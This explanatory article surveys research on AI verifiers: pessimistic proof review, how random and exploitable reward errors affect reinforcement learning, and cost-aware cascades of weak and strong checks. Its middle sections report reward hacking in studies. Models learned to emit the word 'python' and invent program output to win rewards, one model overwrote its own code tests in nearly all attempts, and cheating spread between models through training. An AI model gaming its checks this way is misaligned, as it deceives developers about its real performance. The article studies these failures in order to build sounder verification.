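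Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. At China's 2024 olympiad, it solved four of six problems and part of a fifth. These results show that a verifier without reference answers can guide a model to correct proofs, but not how much of the success came from checking proofs and how much from writing many of them.

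### Why one confirmed fault outweighs many approvals

A proof fails if a single necessary step fails. If one reviewer finds a real gap and eleven others miss it, the proof is wrong, even though a majority vote would accept it.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead reject a proof as soon as any review reports an error. The table shows the effect for 12 independent reviews, assuming that each has a 30% chance of finding the error in a wrong proof and a 2% chance of reporting an error in a correct one.

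| Rule | Wrong proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 30% | 2% |
| Majority of 12 | 4% | almost 0% |
| Any one of 12 | 99% | 22% |

A majority vote finds fewer faults than a single reviewer. The pessimistic rule finds nearly all of them, but the reviewers' small false alarm rates add up.

Reading the whole proof repeatedly is also wasteful, because every review covers the easy parts again. In the version that worked best, the model reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error, so it does at most seven reviews. On 1,000 olympiad-level proofs with human grades, GPT-5-mini rejected about 66% of the wrong proofs in a single review and 82% with this method. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

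Some of that fall came from errors the graders had missed. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but the graders had marked correct. Ten contained a critical error, six had minor errors, and the model's objections to the other four were nonsense. For a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The pessimistic rule therefore works well with a strong reviewer but can make a weak reviewer's verdicts unreliable.

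### Confirming a fault before rejecting

False alarms matter most when correct solutions are rare, because throwing one away may lose a discovery. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) limit the share of correct solutions that a verifier may reject, and try to reject as many wrong ones as possible within that limit. With a limit of 5%, they could not use the rule of rejecting a solution on any one of 16 raw objections, because it rejected too many correct solutions on their set of Putnam problems.

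Their method, from October 2026, separates finding errors from confirming them. Successive model calls search the whole solution for possible errors, then search smaller and smaller parts of it. A validator then receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error, and classifies the error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. This check is run 16 times for each error. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives, and the program rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

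The validator's task is easier than judging a whole solution because it is given the place to check. Nie and colleagues also trained a version of it on errors labelled with the help of reference solutions.

Each method used the same model, the 5% limit and about 128,000 tokens per solution. The last column shows the experts' workload, calculated with the paper's formula, for a case in which 2% of solutions are correct.

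| Method | Wrong Putnam solutions rejected | Solutions an expert reads per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on whole solutions | 41.4% | 31 |
| Proposing and confirming errors | 86.2% | 8 |
| The same, with a trained validator | 94.8% | 4 |

At an illustrative $60 per reading, the cost of expert reading falls from about $1,870 to $220 per correct solution. The checking itself costs about $1.92 per solution, assuming a price of $15 per million tokens.

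The researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the comparison, so someone who has to set it in advance may get worse results. The method also works less well on harder problems. In a comparison with fixed settings on research-level problems, voting rejected 35.9% of the wrong solutions and the trained version rejected 62.3%, so even with the trained version more than a third of the wrong solutions still reached the expert.

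### What passing every review establishes

Shao and colleagues report that when their model fully solved a problem, its proof passed all 64 reviews, and that the model usually identified the real faults in its other proofs. So passing is good evidence that a proof of a competition problem is correct. But the three competitions had only 24 problems, and the researchers don't report how many wrong proofs also passed, which a user would need to know.

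As with any judge, repeating the review doesn't catch a fault that the model misses every time. Suppose 30 of 100 proofs are correct and always pass, and seven of the 70 wrong ones have a fault that the model can't recognise. Even if 6,400 reviews of each proof reject the other 63 wrong ones, seven of the 37 that pass are wrong.

Nie and colleagues ran their method on 11 of OpenAI's mathematics preprints and found mistakes in every one. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after corrections. In a paper on another long-standing conjecture, the method found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI had missed.

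The twelve clean reviews were evidence of what those models could find when they searched in that way. A search that went through the paper piece by piece found the mistake. A developer who can afford one more check will therefore probably gain more from a reviewer that works differently than from a thirteenth round of the same review.

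## What wrong verdicts do in training and selection

When someone relies on a single verdict, a mistake affects one decision. In training, a verifier judges many thousands of attempts, and each verdict makes the model slightly more or less likely to produce similar attempts. The effect of the verifier's mistakes depends mostly on whether they follow a pattern the model can learn.

### How random errors weaken the training signal

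A verifier's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, not on the output's wording, length or other features. A model therefore can't learn to cause such errors.

RLVR algorithms usually subtract the average reward for a problem from the reward of each attempt at it. Attempts above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. As before, *p* is the share of attempts that are correct, *a* the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts and *f* its false positive rate. A correct attempt earns *a* on average and an incorrect one earns *f*, so the average for the problem is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Subtracting this leaves

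correct attempt: *a* − *pa* − (1 − *p*)*f* = (1 − *p*)(*a* − *f*)

incorrect attempt: *f* − *pa* − (1 − *p*)*f* = −*p*(*a* − *f*).

With a perfect verifier, *a* − *f* is 1, and the two results are 1 − *p* and −*p*. Random errors therefore multiply the whole signal by the same number,

*J* = *a* − *f* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate,

which statisticians call Youden's index.

Using the MATH-500 error rates from the discussion of judges, the rule-based checker's *J* is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896, and the language model's is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. If the errors were random, training with the language model as the verifier would get about half the signal that a perfect verifier would provide.

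### What the standard deviation adds

GRPO, the most common training algorithm of this kind, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for the problem. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between correct and incorrect attempts then becomes *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Errors change σ as well as *J*, so the loss of signal depends on how hard the problem is. The table applies this formula to the two verifiers and gives the signal as a share of what a perfect verifier would provide.

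| Attempts that are correct | Rule-based checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 15% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 90% | 68% | 37% |

On a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, a perfect verifier gives almost every attempt a 0. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.14, and dividing rewards by it multiplies the weight of a rare success by about seven. If the verifier is a language model that also gives a 1 to a third of the wrong attempts, the standard deviation rises to 0.48 and the weight is multiplied by only about two. A verifier that accepts many wrong answers therefore does the most harm on hard problems, where a correct attempt is most informative.

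The sign of *J* still determines the direction of learning. To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the test verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
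| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

When *J* is positive, correct attempts receive more reward on average than incorrect ones, and the model improves. When *J* is zero, the verdict carries no information about correctness. A coin toss and a verifier that accepts everything both have a *J* of zero. When *J* is negative, the verifier accepts a larger share of incorrect attempts than of correct ones, and training makes the model worse. In this experiment, a difference of ten percentage points destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

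The two runs with a *J* of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more damage than false negatives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite for two smaller models trained on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. The formula may explain the difference. If 10% of attempts are correct, the signal is 2.6 times as strong with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives. If 90% are correct, it is 2.6 times as strong with the false positives. False positives would then do more damage on the hard Python problems, and false negatives on easier school problems. Neither study tested this explanation.

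### Whether longer training makes up for random errors

In Rad and colleagues' model, noise changes only the speed of learning. Any verifier with a positive *J* eventually leads to the same accuracy, and a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed to get there. Their runs lasted only two passes through the problems, too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

The prediction also assumes that training has no penalty for moving too far from the original model, but many developers add one to keep training stable. Training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, so a weaker pull leaves the model closer to where it started. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with such a penalty, random errors strictly lower the final accuracy.

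The calculation is simple for the version of the algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the model starts with an accuracy of *p*₀ on a problem and β is the strength of the penalty, it ends at

*p*₀e^(*J*/β) / (*p*₀e^(*J*/β) + 1 − *p*₀).

With a starting accuracy of 20% and a β of 0.5, the model reaches 65% with a perfect verifier, 60% with the rule-based checker and 41% with the language model as verifier. More steps don't change these figures, and more computation may not help much either. In the GSM8K experiments, the accuracy gap persisted when the researchers greatly increased the number of attempts per problem.

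Some models nevertheless tolerate a lot of noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards for maths problems, which leaves a *J* of 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 5% to 72% accuracy, compared with 75% without noise. Gupta and Joshi add that the same study's Llama model collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. So developers can't use *J* alone to predict how much noise a particular model can tolerate.

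### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The derivation assumed that the error rates stay constant. If false positives depend on a feature of the output, such as a particular word, the model can learn to produce that feature, and the false positive rate rises during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an error-free verifier and added one rule at a time, such as accepting any answer that contains the word "python". They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 20.6% of the sums before training, and tested it on 500 new ones.

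| Verifier used in training | New sums solved |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two words had such different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. In answers with "python", the models wrote a small Python program and then, since nothing ran it, made up its output. These answers always received a reward of 1, while ordinary arithmetic received 1 only when it was right, so training replaced the arithmetic with invented program output. The word "Certainly" usually opened an otherwise normal solution, so the arithmetic survived. Once nearly every answer contained the word, all the rewards were equal and no longer provided a training signal.

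Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage as the average advantage, according to a perfect verifier, of the outputs that contain the trigger. If it is negative, these outputs tend to be worse than the others, and rewarding them can cause a collapse. How often the trigger appears before training also matters. They repeated the experiment with many three-word triggers on OLMo, a model from another family. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14). "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the outputs before training, and the model trained with it ended up repeating its instructions and solving 2% of the sums. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9%, and the model trained with it stopped using the phrase and solved 89%.

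A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors will harm training. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the true value. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept these wrong answers on only one side of the true value, it made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of outputs. Training still went worse, probably because one-sided errors push the model to overestimate or underestimate.

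False negatives were much less harmful than false positives, even when extreme. When one verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, then received correct rewards and improved normally. Training discourages the patterns that cause false negatives but reinforces those that cause false positives.

These errors were artificial, but real verifiers have produced similar collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept answers starting with typical phrases of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94.26% of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a third study, a model could overwrite the program that tested its code. It did so in 99.9% of attempts by the end of training, and solved 1.2% of the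 problems.

This kind of hacking can also pass from one model to another. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which were cheats. Two of the six models began cheating within the first 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

### Why some studies find noise harmless and others destructive

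A false positive that the model can't exploit often changes little. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with MBPP, the benchmark whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Training with those tests raised the average reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the model had apparently not learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. The higher reward was a measurement error that a developer looking only at the reward would have mistaken for progress.

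This distinction explains why two studies in the survey contradict each other. One concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough, and the other, by Zhu and Kang, that noisy data is destructive. The first study flipped verdicts at random, whereas Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model had given. Training on those answers reinforces mistakes the model already tends to make. Accuracy over five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong references and 9.8 points lower with 100%.

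Even with random noise, the effect depends on how the noise is spread. Flipping all the verdicts for up to 15% of the problems kept the best result within two points of clean training. Flipping only 10% of individual verdicts lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

The distinction between random and exploitable errors is well supported for small models on maths and code. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern with three random seeds, with other training algorithms and with a model of 32 billion parameters. There is little evidence outside that range. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few use a model larger than 32 billion parameters. Several important results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on verifiers for agents, which take many steps and can often change the environment that their verifier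 inspects.

### The dispute over random rewards

The reliance on Qwen matters because Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each attempt by Qwen2.5-Math-7B a random reward, so *J* was zero. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and that most of the gain disappeared on a newer competition benchmark, AIME 2025.

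Researchers have proposed three explanations:

1. **Clipping.** GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. A typical limit is 20% of its current value, so a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. According to *Spurious Rewards*, this favours habits that the model already has, even when the rewards are random.
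2. **Contamination.** The model may have seen the benchmark's problems before, and training may simply bring out answers it has memorised.
3. **Model strength.** Random rewards may do less damage to a model that is already right most of the time, so it can benefit from other effects of training.

In the first explanation, the habit is writing code as part of the reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by the co-author Nathan Lambert, reports that the share of answers with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Strengthening this habit can help because writing code correlates with correct answers in these models, unlike in the experiment with the word "python".

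Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found strong evidence against clipping as the cause. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the part of the signal due to clipping was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. Qwen's accuracy often still improved when they switched clipping off.

The case for contamination starts with this Qwen model's ability, mentioned earlier, to complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their beginnings. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compared correct rewards with random and inverted ones and, according to Gupta and Joshi, found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the model that seem to switch it from reasoning to recalling a memorised answer.

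Chen and colleagues object that contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. A strong Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, before its training became unstable, while a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen model did not make similar gains. But they also write that the models this Llama model was derived from showed contamination on the same benchmark, which weakens the example considerably. Their mathematical argument shows why random rewards harm a strong model less, but it doesn't explain why the model would improve.

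Contamination seems the best explanation for much of the original result, since the gains shrank on newer problems. This doesn't rule out the other explanations, and the studies used different prompts and settings. If a Qwen model trained with a new verifier improves on an old benchmark, the verifier may have contributed nothing to the improvement. Gupta and Joshi recommend adding a comparison run with random rewards, a second model family and a benchmark newer than the model.

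### Why sampling until something passes has a limit

When a system uses a verifier only to choose among outputs, the model doesn't change, so it can't learn to exploit the verifier. But drawing more samples can't remove the verifier's errors.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. The system draws answers until the verifier accepts one. Each draw has a 9% chance of producing an accepted correct answer (0.1 × 0.9) and a 4.5% chance of producing an accepted incorrect one (0.9 × 0.05). In the other 86.5% of cases, the system draws again with the same chances. An accepted answer is therefore twice as likely to be correct as incorrect, however many draws it took. This means 66.7% of accepted answers are correct, the same share as with a single check.

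More samples make the system more likely to find an answer it accepts. They can also lower the share of accepted answers that are correct, because problems differ in difficulty. The last column of the table assumes that the model solves half of the problems 20% of the time and never solves the other half, so 10% of its answers are still correct overall.

| Samples allowed | Chance of an acceptance | Accepted answers correct, equal problems | Accepted answers correct, half unsolvable |
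|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 66.7% | 42.5% |

The second column also applies to the case of equal problems. Every acceptance on an unsolvable problem is wrong, and over 50 attempts the verifier accepts at least one 92% of the time. A system that stops after a few rejections avoids many of these errors but leaves more problems unanswered.

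A verifier that gives scores can do better, because choosing the highest of many scores works like raising the threshold for acceptance. The limit then depends on how many wrong answers get the very highest scores. Gupta and Joshi point out that a small test can't predict this. If one wrong answer in a thousand gets a near-perfect score, a developer who checks 100 wrong answers will probably see none of them, but a system that draws thousands of samples will find several and may choose one.

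## Combining cheap and expensive checks

An organisation can run a cheap, fallible check on every output and an expensive, reliable one only when the cheap check's verdict is doubtful. A simple example is TinyV, the small model that rechecks only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected.

### When to pay for the strong check

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, call the two checks weak and strong verification. The weak verifier gives each output a score *w* between 0 and 1. The strong verifier gives a yes or no, which they treat as the truth. A policy looks at the score and accepts the output, rejects it, or pays for strong verification and follows its verdict. The best policy minimises

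P(strong check) + λ₁ × P(accept unchecked | wrong) + λ₂ × P(reject unchecked | correct).

The second term contains the share of wrong outputs that the policy accepts without a strong check, and the third term contains the share of correct outputs that it rejects without one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily these mistakes count.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that two thresholds are enough if the weak verifier is calibrated, meaning that a share *p* of the outputs with score *p* are correct. An optimal policy then rejects every output below the lower threshold, accepts every output above the upper one and pays for a strong check in between. The thresholds are

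lower = (share of outputs that are correct) / λ₂

upper = 1 − (share of outputs that are wrong) / λ₁.

Suppose half the outputs are correct, λ₁ is 5 and λ₂ is 2. Dividing each weight by one half gives the loss from a single mistake, measured in strong checks, which is 10 for a wrong acceptance and 4 for a wrong rejection. An output with score *w* is wrong with probability 1 − *w*, so the average loss from accepting it is 10(1 − *w*), which is less than one strong check only if *w* is above 0.9. The average loss from rejecting it is 4*w*, which is less than one strong check only if *w* is below 0.25.

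| Score | Share of outputs | Average score | Action | Mistakes, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 40% | 0.10 | Reject | 4% |
| 0.25 to 0.9 | 25% | 0.51 | Strong check | None |
| Above 0.9 | 35% | 0.95 | Accept | 1.75% |

Since half the outputs are correct, the policy wrongly rejects 8% of the correct ones and wrongly accepts 3.5% of the wrong ones. At an illustrative $60 per strong check, checking costs $15 per output instead of $60, a saving of 75%. Including the cost of mistakes raises the total to the equivalent of 0.585 strong checks per output, or about $35, and reduces the saving to 41%.

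The middle range disappears when mistakes cost little compared with a strong check. If a wrong acceptance cost as much as 1.5 strong checks and a wrong rejection as much as 2, either accepting or rejecting the output without a strong check would always have a lower expected cost than running one.

### Calibration and sharpness

To be useful, a calibrated verifier also has to be sharp, which means that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. If half the outputs are correct, a verifier that scores every output 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but at the prices above, every output would still need a strong check.

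Kiyani and colleagues measured sharpness as the average distance of the scores from 0.5, so its maximum is 0.5. When a language model scored solutions to maths problems, sharpness was 0.467 on easy problems and 0.358 on the hardest. On the hardest problems, correct solutions scored 0.64 on average and wrong ones 0.26, but the two groups overlapped so much that many solutions needed a strong check.

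Sharp scores are dangerous if they aren't calibrated. If only 80% of the outputs that score above 0.9 were correct, instead of 95%, wrong acceptances would rise from 1.75% to 7% of all outputs, and the policy would not trigger any more checks. A developer can test calibration on a sample with known answers, but as with any judge, they have to repeat the test for each new model.

### Adjusting the thresholds during use

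Nobody knows the best thresholds in advance, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that adjusts them as outputs arrive. The user sets a target for each type of mistake, such as accepting at most 5% of wrong outputs.

1. The weak verifier scores an output, which places it in the reject, middle or accept range.
2. The algorithm pays for a strong check on every output in the middle range and on a small random share of the others.
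3. If the strong check finds that the output is wrong, the algorithm moves the upper threshold. If the output is correct, it moves the lower one.

When a strong check reveals a wrong output, the upper threshold changes by

step size × (*A* − target) / *q*,

where *A* is 1 if the output was in the accept range and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the probability that an output in its range gets a strong check. With a step size of 0.01, a target of 5% and random checks on 10% of the accept range, a wrong output found there raises the threshold by 0.095. A wrong output found in the middle range lowers it by 0.0005. Dividing by *q* makes each randomly checked output count for ten, because the algorithm checks only one in ten. The movements balance when 5% of wrong outputs score above the threshold.

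The random checks are essential. If an updated model started making fluent mistakes that all scored 0.95, an algorithm without random checks would accept every one of them and never receive a verdict that could move the threshold.

The algorithm's guarantee holds for any sequence of outputs and any weak verifier, even an uncalibrated one, but it includes a margin that is wide at first. With a step size of 0.05, random checks on 10% of outputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs and 3 points after 100,000. In the experiments, error rates were much closer to their targets than the guarantee requires. With 5% targets on maths problems, they were between 4.3% and 5.3%. These are averages over all problems, so a user could still get far more wrong acceptances on one type of problem than on another.

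In the other experiment, a model solved small sudoku puzzles one digit at a time.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Adaptive, 10% targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Adaptive, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With 1% targets, the algorithm used 46% fewer strong checks and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. On the hardest maths problems, where the weak scores were less sharp, it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when every answer got a strong check. The strong verifier had the correct answer in both experiments; it was a program for the puzzles and a language model with the answer key for the maths. The savings are therefore in the number of checks, and it is still unknown how well weak scores predict a paid expert's verdicts.

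### More answers or more checks per answer

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can generate many answers and take a majority vote, or generate fewer and have a model check each one. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. If *S* is the number of solutions, *V* the number of checks per solution and λ the length of a check relative to a solution, the cost is

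*S* × (1 + λ*V*).

When a check is twice as long as a solution, a budget equal to the length of 130 solutions allows 130 solutions and a vote, 26 solutions with two checks each, or two solutions with 32 checks each.

Earlier comparisons ignored the compute used for checking. In one of them, checking each solution 32 times matched the accuracy of majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, which made checking look efficient. When Singhi and colleagues included the compute used for checks, majority voting did better at low compute budgets, and checking did better only at high ones.

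| Model and problems | Compute needed to match voting | Largest reported gain over voting | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, competition maths | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen 7B, competition maths | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 70B, competition maths | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Checking eventually outperforms voting because voting stops improving as more solutions are generated. For the Llama 8B model, voting did not improve beyond about 128 solutions, while checks could still pick out a correct answer that only a few solutions had reached. The advantage of checking was largest on hard problems. On AIME 2024, checking had almost twice the success rate of voting but used 256 times the compute.

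Even when checking is worthwhile, the number of solutions should grow faster with the budget than the number of checks per solution. In the experiments, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. With 16 times the budget, a developer should generate about 4.9 times as many solutions and check each about 2.9 times as often.

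These models are old, and better verifiers make checking more competitive with voting. A model trained to check solutions needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute to reach the same accuracy as one without that training. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Twenty proposed fixes for the same bug may all differ, so a developer has to run tests or use a method such as the tournament described earlier.

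Using a verifier that needs less compute also changes the result. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), Montgomery, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score a solution in one pass, without writing out any reasoning. Choosing the highest-scoring solution worked worse than voting, because a few wrong solutions got very high scores. Adding up the scores of all the solutions with the same answer worked better. If three solutions that answer 12 score 0.9 each and five that answer 15 score 0.3 each, 12 wins by 2.7 to 1.5, although a plain vote would choose 15.

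With 32 solutions per problem on AIME 2025, this weighted vote was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a plain vote and 60.8% for choosing the solution with the highest score. Scoring the solutions added 2% to the compute used to generate them. Checking each solution once with a verifier that wrote out its reasoning added more than 150%.

Montgomery and colleagues found that methods combining voting with scores that take little compute outperformed the reasoning verifier at smaller budgets. The threshold was 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, enough for roughly 35 solutions, or 22.5 minutes on one graphics processor. Above that, additional solutions helped less and the reasoning verifier did better. These thresholds apply to one set of models on one competition.

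A more recent comparison, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), let the system decline to answer when it was unsure. Checking the steps of a proof took about 45,000 output tokens per problem, enough for eight ordinary attempts. Over three runs, the verifier accepted 105 answers, of which 92 were correct (87.6%). When all eight attempts had to agree instead, 29 of 35 accepted answers were correct (82.9%). The difference between the two rates amounts to fewer than two answers out of 35. The verifier also read a lot of text, and with input tokens included, its budget was enough for 19 attempts.

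### Weighting many weak verifiers

A developer can combine dozens of cheap verifiers instead of choosing one. A simple average gives the worst verifier as much influence as the best, but setting better weights normally requires many outputs already labeled correct or incorrect. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how many answers are correct.

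Weaver first turns every score into a yes or no and drops the least useful verifiers. It then uses an equation for each pair. As before, *p* is the share of outputs that are correct, *a* the share of correct outputs that a verifier accepts and *f* its false positive rate. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently,

share that both accept = *p* × *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ × *f*₂.

Suppose half the outputs are correct and each verifier accepts half of them. If two verifiers guess, 25% of outputs will be accepted by both. If each instead accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, that figure rises to 34%. More agreement therefore suggests more accuracy, and with enough pairs Weaver can identify which verifiers are accurate.

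The last step turns the votes into a probability. *Odds Law* (2026) states that when checks are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *a*/*f*. If a good verifier (*a* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3) accepts an output that started at even odds, the odds become 3 to 1. If a poor verifier (*a* = 0.6, *f* = 0.5) then rejects it, the odds fall only to 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71%, whereas an unweighted vote would be tied.

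Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 open models as verifiers to choose among 100 answers by Llama 3.3 70B to each question. Weaver, their method for combining the verifiers' scores, chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average over four benchmarks. Majority voting did so 72.2% of the time, and a plain average of ten highly ranked verifiers 69.1%. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%.

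Running all the verifiers took far more compute than generating the answers, so the researchers trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by 99.97%. It was trained and tested on different questions from the same benchmarks, so it might do less well on a new kind of task.

### Why the fifth check adds less than the first

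Weaver's equation infers accuracy from agreement, but verifiers also agree when they make the same mistakes. Two verifiers whose verdicts were unrelated to correctness would also both accept 34% of the outputs if their verdicts had a correlation of 0.36. Weaver would then overestimate the accuracy of both. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. Kohli's panel had the same problem, and its nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

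*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how much it matters that checks share mistakes when an output has to pass several in a row. In its example, half the outputs are correct and always pass, and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong output.

| Checks passed | Correct, if mistakes are independent | Correct, if mistakes are correlated |
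|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the actual failure rate is 20 times what would be expected if the checks were independent. Each check removes the mistakes that are easy to notice, so a growing share of those left are mistakes that verifiers of this kind tend to miss. Han also shows that if the verifiers have trouble with some correct outputs too, more checks can eventually make the result worse.

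These calculations assume a value for the correlation, but a developer can estimate the real value by collecting outputs known to be wrong and running the verifier twice on each. The outputs should be the generating model's own mistakes, because a verifier may easily detect artificial ones.

As with the reviews of proofs, adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another of the same kind. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), four verifiers with unrelated blind spots lowered the remaining error rate from 25% to 14%. Perfect checks on a random 40% of the outputs lowered it only to 22%, because most of them landed on outputs that the cheap verifier had already judged correctly. Random checks are therefore an inefficient way to remove a verifier's mistakes, though they are a good way to measure them, as in Selective Strong Verification.

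### When checking limits discovery

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and retrain on those that pass. Checking becomes the bottleneck when it costs much more than generating. Suppose a laboratory has $15,000 for each round of protein tests, and each protein costs $0.50 to design and $150 to test. It can design and test about 100 proteins per round. If designs became free, it could still test only 100, but if the price of a test fell by half, it could test about 199. A model whose designs succeeded more often would also help, but one that only produced designs faster would not.

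Checking must also become more accurate as a field matures. Early on, many correct candidates are new. Later, most of them repeat what the system already knows, while wrong candidates keep arriving. In the sparse case, where the same new discovery rarely appears twice in one round, the ratio of wrong to new correct additions is roughly

(false positive rate × share of candidates that are wrong) / (*a* × share that are new and correct).

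The table assumes that half the candidates are wrong and that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones.

| Candidates that are new and correct | Wrong additions, with a 1% false positive rate | False positive rate that keeps wrong additions to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 0.02% |

Most of what the same verifier accepts is wrong once new correct candidates are rare, as on any hard task, and generating more candidates doesn't help. Retraining on the accepted candidates can make this worse, because the model may learn to repeat the mistakes among them. Systems that use proof checkers largely avoid this problem, as long as the formal statements are right.

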